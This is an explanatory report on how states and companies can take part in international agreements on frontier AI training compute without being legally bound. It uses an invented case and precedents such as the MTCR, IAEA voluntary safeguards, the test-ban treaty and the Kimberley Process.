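# International agreements on frontier AI compute with non-binding participants

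## What does it mean to take part without being bound?

An international agreement on frontier AI compute would limit the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train the most capable AI systems. Researchers have proposed several, but none appears to be in force as of October 2026. Some agreements in arms control, trade and environmental policy are tiered, meaning that they have more than one class of participation. Members are states that accept legal duties. Non-binding participants, which may be states or companies, have a recognised role and may make promises, but they have no legal duties under the agreement. States and companies with no role are outsiders.

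In an invented case, ten states conclude a treaty under which none of them may permit a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a fixed size. An eleventh state, Norland, has 70 percent of the world's large data centres, and Tarn, a company with its headquarters there, operates most of them. Norland and Tarn don't accept the limit, but both agree to attend the yearly meeting and report every run above that size. The limit's coverage, meaning the share of compute it applies to, is then at most the 30 percent outside Norland. The reporting arrangement could cover much more if Norland and Tarn keep their word.

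What exactly the two of them have taken on depends on some fairly old treaty law and on how their promises are worded.

### Parties, signatories and third states

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a text titled "accord" or "memorandum" can be a treaty. A state is a party once it has agreed to be bound and the treaty has taken effect for it. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). The ten states are parties in this sense.

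Signing a treaty often doesn't amount to consent to be bound by it, because many treaties also require ratification, a later act by which the state confirms that it accepts the duties. In the meantime, a signatory has a narrower duty under Article 18. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Suppose that Norland had signed the compute treaty and, before ratifying it, let Tarn start a run at ten times the limit. The ten could argue that this defeats the treaty's purpose, since the system they wanted to prevent would now exist. Norland could reply that the treaty would still serve its purpose by limiting all later runs. Article 18 gives no test for choosing between these readings, and Norland could end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

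In the case described, Norland has not signed and is a third state. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. An obligation arises only if the parties intend the clause to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). A right requires less, because Article 36 presumes the third state's assent until it indicates otherwise.

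Whether Norland has a legal duty to report therefore depends partly on the wording of its letter of participation. If the treaty has a clause on reports from non-members, and Norland writes that it accepts the obligation in that clause, it has a legal duty on this point but remains a third state for everything else. Under Article 37, neither side can then revoke or change the duty alone, unless they had agreed otherwise. If Norland writes only that it intends to send reports, no such duty arises. The ten might also grant a seat at the yearly meeting as a right to any state that reports its large runs. Under Article 36, a state that exercises a right must comply with the conditions attached to it, so on a straightforward reading this condition would require Norland to report only if it attends the meeting.

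A treaty rule can also come to bind third states as customary international law, which Article 38 does not rule out. A training limit would be unlikely to become customary law if ten states had adopted it just last year and the state with most of the data centres had objected.

### Why Tarn cannot simply join

The United Nations convention covers treaties between states, and under Article 6 every state can conclude them. Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law", a category that includes international organisations but ordinarily not companies. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) similarly allows only states, their agencies and intergovernmental organisations to be parties to an international agreement.

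Non-binding agreements are not automatically open to companies either. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that works on codifying international law, is preparing conclusions on such agreements. Its drafting committee left the phrase "other entities" out of the definition because readers might take it to include private bodies, which lie outside the project, according to the committee's chair (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*).

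A treaty normally applies to a company through a state. A member that has promised to prevent oversized training runs has to make and enforce rules for the companies on its soil. Since a treaty ordinarily binds each party for its entire territory (Article 29), those rules would cover a Tarn data centre in any of the ten states. They would not cover Tarn's data centres in Norland, its home state, whose law governs its headquarters and main operations. Tarn can still sign a contract that some country's courts will enforce, or make a political commitment, which is a public promise not meant to be legally enforceable. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that AI diplomacy generally involves many kinds of participant, but that states keep the decisive say over setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out commitments. Tarn's data centres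 may give it more influence than several of the ten governments have, without giving it a state's legal standing.

### Binding texts, bound participants and precise clauses

Norland can join a binding agreement on compute and remain free to train whatever it likes. The agreement is binding because the ten states meant it to create legal duties, but Norland is not among the states it binds. Whether an agreement is binding is also separate from what each clause demands. A voluntary code can contain exact numbers and dates, while a treaty whose main article read "the parties shall endeavour to keep training runs at a responsible scale" would legally bind all ten states without constraining them, since nobody could tell when one had broken it.

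Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer a vocabulary for this. They describe international rules along three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule binds in law, so that other states can judge conduct by the rules and procedures of international law.
- Precision is the degree to which a rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
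- Delegation is the degree to which third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. "Hard law" ranks high on all of them, or at least on obligation and delegation, while "soft law" covers the many partial combinations. The existing examples in the table are theirs, and the compute clauses are invented.

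| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Existing example | What a compute clause of this type might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | No party shall permit a run above the limit; a tribunal rules on breaches |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | The same limit, with no tribunal |
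| High | Low | Low | Vienna ozone convention (1985) | The parties shall take appropriate measures against excessive runs |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Participants intend to report runs above the limit within 30 days |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven | Leaders discuss compute at their yearly summit |

Norland's promise belongs in the fourth row. It may be as exact as the ten states' duty, so a reader who compares only the numbers in the two documents can miss the difference between the promise and the duty.

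Precision is also easy to mistake for strictness. Abbott and colleagues point out that if drivers would do 50 miles per hour anyway, an instruction to "drive slowly" might slow them more than a speed limit of 55. Similarly, a treaty limit set well above the largest training run anyone plans would be hard law, but it would not change what anyone does.

Members are also less tightly bound than the word "binding" suggests. Most arms control treaties repeat a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. While a member stays in, however, the others can make a legal claim against it, demand reparation and take proportionate measures in return. If Norland, as a non-binding participant, stops sending reports, the members can protest or stop inviting it.

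Abbott and colleagues left open in 2000 how much the difference between binding and non-binding commitments matters in practice. They noted that states choose carefully between the two, which suggests that governments, at least, believe the difference is real. That is weaker evidence than a difference in behaviour would be. They also declined to rank harder law above softer law. States often settle for less obligation, precision or delegation where they contest the norms and guard their autonomy, because they would not accept a harder text. Frontier AI looks like such a field, and in the invented case the realistic alternative to Norland's soft promise may be no promise.

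### How drafters signal the choice

A document's title proves little about whether it is binding, so negotiators show their intent through the wording of the text. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the United States said it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for texts that create legal rights or duties. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises officials to replace the treaty term "Parties" with "Participants", and "shall" with "should", "intend to" or "expect to". In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution* with Qatar's foreign ministry, the "Participants" likewise "express their understanding" rather than agree.

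Using "will" does not reliably make a commitment non-binding. Aust's *Modern Treaty Law and Practice*, a treatise that the United States quotes in its submission, gives "will" as an example of a less mandatory word that states use instead of "shall". But in the same *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department recommends avoiding "will", because the United States may still consider a commitment that uses it binding. It adds that the United States has concluded memoranda of understanding that it regards as binding agreements. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether "Norland will report all runs above the limit" binds Norland.

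The safest course is for an agreement to state explicitly whether it is binding. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reproduces the conclusions that the International Law Commission provisionally adopted in 2026. Under those conclusions, whether an agreement binds depends on the participants' intention, and an express statement that it does not bind is "normally sufficient" to identify that intention. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, which could include a text that disclaims legal force but also sets up a dispute-settlement procedure.

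Some instruments deliberately combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova mentions the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, which came up in the Commission through its work on piracy. Both are expressly non-binding except for one provision, which covers mutual assistance in the Yaoundé text and consultations in the Jeddah one. Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on the topic, had written that any such provision turns the whole text into a treaty. When colleagues raised these examples, he promised to address them in the commentary. Whether one binding provision has that effect matters for compute, because a voluntary code with a binding clause on reporting is an obvious offer to a state like Norland.

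The word "agreement" is itself in dispute. The United States wants the Commission to stop using it for non-binding texts, arguing that most states reserve it for binding ones. Fife reports that the drafting committee kept the word but added that states may continue to use it as they like.

Some purposes require a binding agreement. The United States includes among them duties to share costs, the allocation of intellectual property, and privileges and immunities for personnel on another state's territory. If the ten states wanted to send inspectors with immunity from local law into Norland's data centres, Norland would have to accept a binding agreement for that purpose, even if the rest of its participation were voluntary.

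### What compute is, and why limits aim at it

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. In a training run, thousands of these chips work on one model for weeks or months and adjust its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the size of a run is the total number of them:

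total FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

A training threshold is a total number of operations above which a rule requires a developer to report a training run or obtain a licence for it, or forbids the run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a little over three months on 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Twice as many chips would halve the time but not change the total.

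Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. He says that by 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used this threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

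Before a model is trained, a regulator can use compute as a stand-in for what the model will be able to do. A rule about capabilities themselves would be more direct, as Belfield concedes, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it.

Compute is convenient to regulate because it is physical. A large run needs a conspicuous building, a great deal of electricity and a steady supply of the newest chips. Someone can count all of these, though checking that the count is honest is a separate problem. There are also few suppliers. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He says regulators could concentrate on the five to ten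 biggest developers, and governments could make access to the newest chips depend on compliance.

However, the same concentration of compute also creates the problem of Norland. When few parties hold compute, a regulator has few places to monitor, but one party's refusal can remove most of the coverage.

The main weakness of a compute limit is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year and the treaty sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A system that needs 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty enters into force would need only 10²⁶ three years later, and anyone could then train it without exceeding the limit. Belfield accepts that significant algorithmic gains would make his proposals "much less motivating", as would advances in distributed training, in which a developer spreads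 one run over several sites.

Compute thresholds have to change over time, but there are reasons to move them in either direction. Belfield expects them to rise, so that they cover only the handful of systems at the frontier. That suits a rule for monitoring the most advanced systems. If a rule is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve.

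Either way, someone has to change the reporting threshold, and treaty law makes this slow. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it (Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties), so the ten members could end up with two different thresholds. They could avoid this by letting a technical body set and revise the threshold. Norland's promise would need to be dealt with separately. If its letter mentions only the original threshold and the members later lower theirs, Norland will not have promised to report runs that fall between the two.

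## How can a state take part without being bound?

Norland's promise would keep up with the members' threshold if its letter also covered later changes. Some states have made this kind of promise under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in which 35 governments restrict their exports of missiles, drones and related technology. These states follow the regime's rules from outside, without a vote on them, an arrangement known in the regime as adherence.

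Adherence is one of five ways a state can take part in an agreement without being bound by some or all of its legal duties. It can also offer selected sites for inspection, prove that it complies with a treaty it has not joined, sign a treaty without ratifying it, or attend meetings as an observer.

### Adherence to the missile regime

Seven industrialised states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Under its guidelines, governments decide case by case whether to allow exports of the items listed in its annex. Category I covers the most sensitive items, including complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Governments are expected to refuse these exports nearly always. They have more discretion over Category II, which covers less capable systems and many parts and materials that also have civilian uses.

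*The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes the regime's guidelines as politically rather than legally binding, and each government keeps the final say over its own exports. The regime's 35 "partners" are therefore not legally bound. Like adherents, they have made political commitments, but they also take the regime's decisions and share confidential information.

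The partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) created a formal adherence procedure in 2014. A state writes to the French foreign ministry, which handles the regime's correspondence, and makes a political commitment to control everything in the annex according to the guidelines, including any later changes to either document. Adherence needs no approval, whereas any partner can veto an application for membership. Türkiye blocked Cyprus's application for many years, but Cyprus could still adhere, and the MTCR's *Membership* page now lists it as an adherent alongside Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

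In return, adherents get briefings on changes to the annex and can propose their own. They can meet the regime's chair and, if the partners agree, see presentations by licensing and enforcement experts. They do not attend the meetings where partners exchange intelligence on missile programmes and on attempts to buy parts illegally. The regime has no inspectors, so nobody checks on site whether an adherent keeps its promise.

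Only three states used the procedure in its first eight years. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that governments may see it as "second class membership" and fear that adherents will never become partners. The benefits also depended on how much effort each year's chair made, and many officials outside the regime didn't know about them. Brockmann and colleagues list China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea as past and current missile suppliers outside the regime, and none of these is among the four adherents.

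More states follow the guidelines than the short list of adherents suggests. A growing number do so voluntarily and have adopted versions of the European Union's control list. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* page lists Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as less formal adherents, and notes that China has agreed to apply the guidelines.

### What adherence was worth in US law

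The United States offered a larger reward. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* section requires the president to sanction any foreign company or person who knowingly transfers controlled items that contribute to missiles in a non-adherent country. For Category II items, the offender loses US missile-related contracts and licences for two years. For Category I items, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for military goods for at least two years. If the transfer contributed substantially to a missile programme, the president must also ban imports of the offender's products. The president can waive the sanctions if he judges this essential to national security.

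The law exempts exports authorised by an adherent's government and exports to buyers in an adherent country, but it defines an adherent differently from the regime. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* and the definitions that follow it, a country outside the regime qualifies only if it applies the controls under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. On that wording, sending a letter to Paris would not qualify a country by itself.

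Congress narrowed the exemption for understandings concluded after 1 January 2000. The other country must now either specifically agree not to make the forbidden transfers or accept that the United States may still sanction them. When US action makes a country an adherent, the president must also report to Congress on its non-proliferation record, and the intelligence services must disclose any credible information about forbidden transfers in the previous two years. One national government therefore checked adherence in this sense, for its own purposes.

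### China, Israel and India

Israel pledged to adhere to the regime after US intelligence agencies found in 1991 that a company affiliated with its government had shipped key ballistic missile components to South Africa. President George H. W. Bush waived sanctions a month after the pledge, and the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Won't Be Punished for Its Missile Exports* reports that, according to Israeli sources, he had taken it into account. US officials also mentioned that week's Middle East peace conference. JTA's *Sanctions waived against Israel after it sold arms to Pretoria* reports that administration officials later confirmed that the waiver followed a promise by Israel not to repeat the offence.

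With China, the United States went through this sequence several times. Kan (2012), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, records the main steps in a dispute over the M-11, a short-range missile that meets the Category I threshold:

- In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over M-11 technology that Chinese entities had sent to Pakistan. China tentatively promised to abide by the regime in November 1991 and February 1992, and the United States waived the sanctions in March 1992.
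- In August 1993 it imposed new sanctions over further M-11 equipment. China promised in October 1994 not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold, and another waiver followed in November.
- In November 2000 the United States concluded that Pakistan had also received complete M-11s. It waived sanctions in exchange for another promise, which included publishing export controls.
- In September 2001 it sanctioned a Chinese company for sending Category II items to Pakistan.

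The United States and China had never settled exactly what China had accepted. A 1996 State Department fact sheet mentioned both the guidelines and the annex, but according to a Senate committee report from 2000, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. Without the annex, China's promise would have no agreed list of the goods it covered. In August 2002, China published its own control list, modelled on the regime's.

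US law also made the facts harder to establish. A former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center testified in 1998 that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s in November 1992, but the Clinton administration reached a formal finding only in 2000. The State Department said it needed a high standard of evidence. Kan reports that critics in Congress accused the administration of delaying the finding to avoid a decision on sanctions. When a penalty is automatic, a government that doesn't want to impose it has a reason to leave the facts undetermined.

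China's behaviour did change. The Wisconsin Project's *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”* places the end of major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles after China's commitments, which began in the mid-1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to US government sources, the Chinese state is no longer directly involved in such transfers, but companies and individuals based in China continue to supply missile programmes. In April 2026 the State Department described entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment. The pledges may have helped to stop the state's own sales, but their separate effect is hard to estimate because Washington was also offering satellite licences and nuclear cooperation. The pledges did much less to stop trade by firms that the government couldn't or didn't control.

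In a July 2005 joint statement with President George W. Bush, India promised "harmonization and adherence" to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). A House bill on the US–India nuclear deal would have attached a consequence in US law to this political promise by ending nuclear exports to India if it made a significant missile transfer outside the guidelines, according to Arms Control Wonk's *India and the MTCR* (2006). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-India Bilateral Understanding* (2011) then revised US export rules and moved India into the country group for MTCR partners. India became a partner only in June 2016, by a consensus decision announced in the MTCR's *Chairs’ statement on the accession of the Republic of India* (2016). China applied in 2004 and is still outside, in part because the United States objected to weaknesses in its export controls.

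### Inspections that a state offers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's records and inspects its sites to verify that no material has gone into weapons. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty and take part in inspections voluntarily. As parties, they are still bound by other obligations, such as never transferring nuclear weapons to anyone.

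The United States first offered to accept inspections in 1967, while governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Industrial states without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, worried that safeguards would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. The US offer covered all its nuclear facilities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed in later years. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's voluntary safeguards apply to civil reactors.

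Each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA. The state gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses where to apply safeguards. The agreement is a binding treaty, so once the agency has selected a plant, the state must provide records and admit inspectors. But the state decides which facilities to list and can remove one later, so the scope of its duty is voluntary. Making the offer brings the state no additional votes, but it does give the state an answer to the charge that safeguards discriminate against countries without nuclear weapons. The agency gets experience at advanced plants.

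In practice, the IAEA inspects only a small share of the eligible sites because its budget is limited and inspectors learn little by checking for secret diversion into weapons in a state that openly makes them elsewhere. Each year it concludes only that material at the selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. For some states without nuclear weapons, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.

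### Treatment as a party on proof of compliance

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires parties to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with states that have not joined, and to ban imports from those states of some products that contain the substances. These restrictions make staying out more expensive.

Paragraph 8 of the same article makes an exception, allowing parties to trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the protocol's control measures and trade restrictions, and if it has submitted data to show this. The non-party makes no promise about future years and has no vote, even on its own case. The parties judge its compliance mainly from the figures it supplies, since the protocol has no permanent inspection body.

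The exception is a burdensome way to avoid a legal duty. The state must cut its use of the substances and report as a party would, and refuse trade with other non-parties, without a say in the rules. The exception makes most sense for a state that accepts the policy but has a slow legislature or a constitutional obstacle to ratification.

The parties made a similar exception in 2003, when trade restrictions on a group of substitute chemicals were about to affect states that had not accepted a recent amendment. They temporarily exempted any such state that declared it intended to ratify, certified that it complied with the existing rules and submitted data. Every UN member state had ratified the original protocol by 2009. The exception may have helped a few of them through the transition, but the trade restrictions and the protocol's funding for developing countries probably did more to bring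 them in.

### Signature without ratification

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex. The list was meant to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, so it covers those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

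The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the first day, in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48 in October 1999. China also signed in 1996 and, as Kan notes, had not ratified either. Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, bringing the number of required ratifications still missing to nine. The treaty cannot enter into force until all nine states ratify, even though more than 170 others have done so.

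By signing, the United States has nevertheless gained a substantial role. The signatories set up a commission in Vienna, where each has a vote, and began building a worldwide monitoring system before the ban was law. The system is planned to have 337 facilities, including stations that detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles. The United States hosts more than thirty of these and pays over a fifth of the commission's budget. All signatories can use the data, and the network detected each of North Korea's six declared tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty's on-site inspections can begin only once it enters into force.

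Until then, signatories have only the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear test would do so. In 2018 the United States announced that it would not seek ratification, though it would keep supporting the monitoring system. The announcement could be read as ending the duty, but the United States did not formally notify the treaty's depositary that it had ended, unlike in 2002, when it sent such a notice for the International Criminal Court's statute.

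The United States had already stopped nuclear testing in 1992, before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it had data from more than a thousand earlier tests. The absence of US tests in the quarter-century after it signed is therefore weak evidence that the signature restrained it. The signature's clearest result is the monitoring system, which gives every signatory evidence about the others' conduct.

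### Observer status

Observers can usually attend meetings, receive documents and speak, but can't vote. They typically make no commitments about their conduct, so there is no compliance to verify. The Montreal Protocol admits any non-party state as an observer on these terms. The MTCR has no observer category, which is unsurprising given that its partners share classified intelligence.

Some agreements attach conditions to observer status. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, observer states pay a share of the costs of the meetings they attend. Germany attended the first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, while saying it would not join, and did not attend the third in 2025. The World Trade Organization treats observer status as a step towards membership and requires all observers except the Holy See to start accession negotiations within five years.

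### When a declaration binds by itself

A state that wants to avoid legal duties also has to be careful about what it says in public. In the early 1970s, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. During 1974, the French president and ministers said publicly that France would move to underground testing after that year's series. France had signed nothing with either country and did not appear in court.

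The Court held in its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974 that the statements bound France. A public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if other states do not accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. France could not reconsider whenever it liked, because other states were entitled to rely on its word. The Court concluded by nine votes to six that the applicants had obtained what they wanted and that it had nothing left to decide.

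The Court also said in these judgments that it would interpret such statements restrictively when they reduce a state's freedom of action. In 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case to challenge French underground tests, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere. In a 1986 border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the Court found that a remark by Mali's president to the press did not bind Mali, because the two states could easily have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one.

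By this test, an MTCR adherence letter is unlikely to bind, because the adherence procedure describes it as a political commitment. China's statement in 2000 that it had "no intention" of helping others to develop nuclear-capable missiles sounds more like a description of policy than an undertaking. A head of government who says "my country will permit no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before 2030" is more likely to have created a legal obligation.

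### Which routes could carry over to compute?

| Route | Duties | Benefits | Vote | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence (MTCR) | Political promise to apply the export rules and later changes | Briefings; exemption from some US sanctions under a separate understanding | No | None by the regime; US intelligence watches transfers |
| Voluntary offer (IAEA safeguards) | Binding access to selected sites on a list that the state controls | Answers the charge of discrimination | No additional vote | The IAEA, at sites it selects from the list |
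| Proof of compliance (Montreal Protocol) | None in law, but must act as a party does to keep the benefit | Trade with parties | No | Parties review the data it submits |
| Signature only (test-ban treaty) | Must not defeat the treaty's purpose | Monitoring data; a role in the preparatory commission | Yes, in the commission | Remote monitoring; no on-site inspections yet |
| Observer status | Usually none; sometimes a share of costs | Attendance, documents and a chance to speak | No | None |

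Adherence would be easiest to apply to controls on chip exports, because the MTCR is itself a set of export controls. The MTCR is weaker evidence that adherence would work for a limit on training, which would restrict what Norland allows at home. China could keep its promises under the MTCR and still build as many missiles as it liked for its own forces. For either kind of control, Norland's letter could copy the clause on later changes, and it should name the exact list or threshold Norland accepts, to avoid the kind of trouble that arose over China and the annex.

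The voluntary offer suits Norland best, since it was designed for states that held the capability and would not give it up. Norland could list Tarn's commercial data centres, leave out military ones and let inspectors choose which to visit. The inspections would help to show whether Tarn's reports on those sites were accurate. But a developer can start a run at an unlisted site without moving any material there, so clean results from the listed sites would be weak evidence about Norland as a whole. The offer would be more useful if the members also knew, perhaps from sales records, what share of Norland's chips were at the listed sites.

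Exempting a non-member that proves it complies works only if the members control something it needs. In the invented case, the members hold at most 30 percent of the large data centres, so they have little to withhold unless they also make the chips or the chipmaking machines. Norland wouldn't qualify anyway, because it rejects the limit. The exemption would suit another state that keeps its runs below the limit but can't get a treaty through its parliament.

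States could follow the test-ban treaty's example by building and testing a monitoring system for data centres before a compute limit becomes binding, with holdouts such as Norland paying part of the cost and sharing the results. The test-ban treaty also cannot enter into force until certain named states ratify it. If a compute treaty had the same rule and named Norland, Norland could veto the whole agreement. The ten members could avoid this by bringing the limit into force among themselves.

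Observer status alone would not limit compute, but it requires little of Norland, and the members could make it conditional on reports of large runs. If they wanted more than a political promise to report, they could ask Norland's head of government to declare publicly and expressly that Norland accepts a legal duty to send the reports.

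## How can a company take part in an agreement between states?

A declaration by Norland's head of government would bind Norland, but Tarn operates the data centres and knows what its chips are doing. A company ordinarily can't be a party to a treaty, so the ten members would have to involve Tarn in some other way. They could invite it to their meetings or ask it to sign a code of conduct, but neither would normally impose a legal duty on it. To bind Tarn, they would need a contract or the law of a state.

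### Diamond companies as observers

The Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds to keep conflict diamonds out of legal trade. Rebel movements sell conflict diamonds to pay for wars against governments. Under the founding text, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2002), each participating government should ensure that every exported shipment has a certificate, and should allow no trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. These are political commitments, as the word "should" suggests, and governments carry them out through their own laws. Companies and campaign groups may attend meetings as observers, but governments make the decisions by consensus.

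Like Tarn, the diamond company De Beers held most of what the scheme had to control. It had until recently controlled more than 80 percent of rough diamonds, according to a case study by ODI, a development think tank. The industry largely ignored conflict diamonds until 2000, when a Canadian campaign group and the UN Security Council published reports on the trade.

Observer status gave the diamond industry considerable work and access. In 2014 its representative body, the World Diamond Council, sat on every working group, joined review visits to participating countries and chaired the group of diamond experts, according to the council's *WDC 2014 Annual Report*. It also hosted the scheme's administrative support.

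The council could not change the rules, however. In November 2025 it campaigned to extend the definition of conflict diamonds to cover violence by militias, criminal networks and private military companies. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports that 30 countries endorsed the change, including every African country present. The EU, Britain, Canada and a few others blocked it because it left out violence by state forces, which the council's president did not want to mention. The council appealed again for a decision at the next plenary, but governments still failed to agree, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* (December 2026).

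The industry also made its own promises, agreeing in January 2003 to adopt a code of conduct and a system of warranties, according to the campaign group Global Witness (2004). According to the founding text, independent auditors would verify the warranties and the industry would penalise offenders. JCK reported that when Global Witness and Amnesty International surveyed leading companies in the United States and Britain, fewer than one in five of those that replied in writing gave a meaningful account of their policy. Global Witness complains on its *Kimberley Process* page that the trade has still not delivered warranties that outsiders can verify. The group gave up its observer seat in 2011. A critic quoted by Daily Maverick (2011) thought the scheme had its roles the wrong way round, because the companies held the information and the leverage but had no duties.

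Diamond companies closely follow one part of the scheme, the certificate requirement, because customs officers in participating countries can stop a shipment that has no certificate. National law imposes this requirement, and it would apply even if the industry had no observers in the scheme.

### Sector members of the telecommunication union

Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as "sector members" of any of its three branches, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. Sector members pay an annual fee and can submit proposals, chair study groups and help adopt technical recommendations. They cannot vote at the conferences where states revise the ITU's treaties. A company ordinarily needs its home state's approval to join, so Norland could keep Tarn out of a similar body.

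The ITU's recommendations are voluntary unless a state writes them into law, but many are widely used. One sets the format of the certificates that secure websites, and another, developed jointly with other standards bodies, sets one of the most common methods of compressing video. Companies adopt these standards because their equipment has to work with everyone else's. Tarn would not have that reason to adopt a common method of counting FLOP, since its data centres would run just as well without one. The ITU is therefore a better model for writing technical rules on compute than for getting companies to follow them.

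### A code for security firms

Private security firms committed serious abuses in Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2000s. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross responded by organising talks among governments, which produced the Montreux Document in 2008. It is not binding, but it restates the legal duties that states already have when such firms are involved and lists good practices for supervising them. Seventeen states supported it at first, and 61 now do, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's web page *The Montreux Document*.

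Private security companies have a separate text, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* (Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser, 2016) reports that 58 companies signed the code in November 2010 and that more than 700 had done so within three years. Signing was only a public promise, and the drafters expected that a voluntary code might lack enforcement. In 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups therefore set up an association, ICoCA, to certify and monitor firms and handle complaints.

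Companies can block changes to the code of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). Under ICoCA's *The Articles of Association*, a change needs two-thirds of the votes in each of three groups (governments, companies and civil society), so just over a third of the companies voting can stop it. A firm can also become an affiliate, which has no vote and no deadline for certification. According to ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct* (2024), affiliates must still report to the association and accept its monitoring.

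*Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019), which drew on interviews, public records and its authors' own observation of the process, found some improvement, but even the most highly regarded firms failed to meet many of the human rights requirements. The authors doubted that the audits were independent, because they rested on private contracts between each firm and its certifier. They also judged that the association itself had limited effectiveness because its procedures were compromises among the groups that run it. The Swiss government is more confident, though it helped to create the system. Its statement in ICoCA's *Switzerland* (2024) describes hiring member companies as a reliable way for governments to meet their obligations.

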